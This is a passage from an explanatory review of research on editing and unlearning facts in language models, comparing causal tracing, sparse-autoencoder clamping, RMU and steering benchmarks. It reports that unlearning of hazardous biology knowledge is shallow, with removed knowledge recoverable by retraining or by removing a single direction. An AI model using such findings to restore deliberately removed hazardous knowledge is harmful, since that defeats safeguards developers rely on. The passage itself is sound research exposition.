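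The training prompts all had the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". When the researchers asked multiple-choice questions instead, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully. Their accuracy on the new answer was more than 40% higher than for edits to any other choice of components.

They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit had removed the old facts, this retraining shouldn't bring them back for the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits.

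Probes gave a similar result. In models edited using causal tracing, probes in the early layers could still read the true sport almost perfectly. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two tests because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers, so editing those layers is bound to affect what probes can read.

The advantage didn't appear in every test. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, most choices of which components to edit worked about equally well. On general facts from Meng and colleagues' dataset, lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions, but retraining showed no difference between the methods because none of the edited models relearned anything.

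Guo and colleagues present their results as a qualification of Hase and colleagues' conclusion, and the two papers are compatible. Both find causal tracing to be a poor guide, but the two groups evaluate edits differently. Hase and colleagues mainly measure whether the new answer outscores the old one on the original kind of prompt, which an override can achieve from almost any layer. In the Spain example, the override outscores the original answer by 30 to 10. But if a multiple-choice question triggers only a quarter of the edit's effect and all of the original signal, "Spain" scores higher, by 10 to 7.5. Editing the layers that supply the 10 points prevents this. So a fact's location matters little for changing one answer, but it matters a good deal for removing the old one.

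Success on RAVEL's tests is closer to the first kind, because a swap does not change the weights that look up "Europe" for Paris.

### Removing knowledge with sparse autoencoders

Unlearning means removing a whole area of knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They used the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. For the older of the two models, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

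To choose latents, they discarded those active on more than about 1% of ordinary Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often each was active on biology text. Whenever a chosen latent became active, they set its activation to a fixed negative number.

Setting latents to zero, as the deletion tests SCR and TPP do, had no effect. One latent responds to text about evolution and natural selection, with a maximum activation of about 11. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the correct answer over 99% probability when this latent was set to zero, and lowering it to −5 changed little. At around −20, the model gave over 99% probability to a wrong answer, which is different from not knowing the answer.

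A standard autoencoder never produces a negative latent, so this edit puts the model into a state that no text could lead to. RAVEL's swaps use only values that a latent takes on real prompts. An autoencoder could do well on one test and badly on the other, because RAVEL requires latents that can be swapped cleanly, while this edit requires latents that detect a topic and can disrupt the model's handling of it.

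Farrell and colleagues tested whether the latents' own directions matter. They still used the biology latents as detectors, but made each one trigger a large negative value on a randomly chosen latent instead of on itself. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge than the original edit and did more general damage. In the older model, it worked about as well as the original edit, so the biology latents may have done little more in that model than detect biology and trigger a disturbance.

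The main comparison was with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes three layers to distort the model's vectors on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. Editing latents could remove about as much knowledge from Gemma-2-2B as RMU, but it damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did. However, it seemed to interfere less with predicting ordinary web text.

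RMU doesn't clearly erase the knowledge either. After RMU, the older Gemma model chose option A on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. Other researchers have recovered a significant part of the knowledge from RMU-trained models by removing a single direction from their vectors. Clamping latents leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is certainly still there. Farrell and colleagues suggest that clamping could still be useful for a model that users can only reach through a company's servers, where the company controls every run.

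Other researchers have since defended the approach. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for clamping latents under certain conditions. Work on unlearning with autoencoders continued into September 2026 with *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026). The second paper proposes contrastive training of autoencoders to make removal more selective.

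### Steering open-ended text

Unlearning tests mostly use multiple-choice questions, whereas steering aims to change what a model writes. In *AxBench* (2025), the model has to follow an ordinary instruction and include a given concept in its response. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

Another simple alternative is difference-in-means. Researchers average a model's vectors over texts that contain a concept, subtract the average over texts that don't, and add the result to the residual stream. The method needs labelled examples for each concept but hardly any training.

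Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* was unfair to autoencoders because of how it chose the latents. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. They also found that very sparse latents may not be necessary for steering. This is consistent with results on RAVEL, where scores tend to rise when more latents are active.

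However, better selection doesn't always help, as latents chosen by a trained mask still did no better than neurons in MIB's city test. This may be because the tests penalise different things. A response about Paris that also mentions French food can be good steering, but RAVEL penalises such side effects.

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) attribute part of the problem to the rule that latents can't be negative, which means that a concept with two opposite sides, such as male and female, needs two latents. Their autoencoder keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so a single latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report that this method matches or beats difference-in-means in tests on four language models. It might help with an attribute such as a laureate's gender, but it's less clear why it would help with continents, which don't come in opposite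 pairs.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported that classifiers trained directly on a model's vectors detected harmful requests better than classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, and it decided to make SAE research a lower priority. The test measured detection, so it provides little evidence about how cleanly latents can be edited.

### Does a higher RAVEL score mean a better edit?

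SAEBench is the most direct comparison among these studies, because Karvonen and colleagues ran both RAVEL and an unlearning test on the same autoencoders. The unlearning test follows Farrell and colleagues in clamping the latents that are often active on the biology text. It counts only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 99% of the original. An autoencoder scores well if the model then gets many biology questions wrong.

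The basic ReLU autoencoder has the lowest RAVEL scores but does about as well as the other designs on unlearning. This suggests that a developer couldn't rely on RAVEL rankings to choose an autoencoder for removing knowledge.

This is only weak evidence against a link, though. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on just one of the available unlearning datasets, and Chanin left the unlearning test out of his audit because it needs a chat model, so the test's reliability is unknown. The two tests also edit different latents, those that carry a city's country in one and those that are active on biology text in the other. None of the studies described here scores a feature for disentanglement and then uses the same feature for a lasting edit, so they leave the link untested.

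ROME would make such a test fairly simple, because it acts on the same vector as RAVEL, at the last token of the entity's name. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto a continent feature found by MDAS. In place of step 2 of ROME, we could set

$$v_* = W k_* + \Pi\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}}).$$

The edited layer would then add the same difference as an interchange intervention, but on every run. The feature's Cause and Isolation scores should carry over to questions about Paris to the extent that the key for Paris is the same in every context.

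The RAVEL scores would not predict how an edit to Paris affects Lyon, because a RAVEL test never changes the weights. If Lyon's key gives a fraction of 0.2 in the formula for ROME's side effects, Lyon also moves a fifth of the way from Paris's continent to Tokyo's. The neighbourhood score would detect this shift. Retraining on half of the edited cities, as Guo and colleagues did with athletes, would then show whether the old continents come back for the other half.
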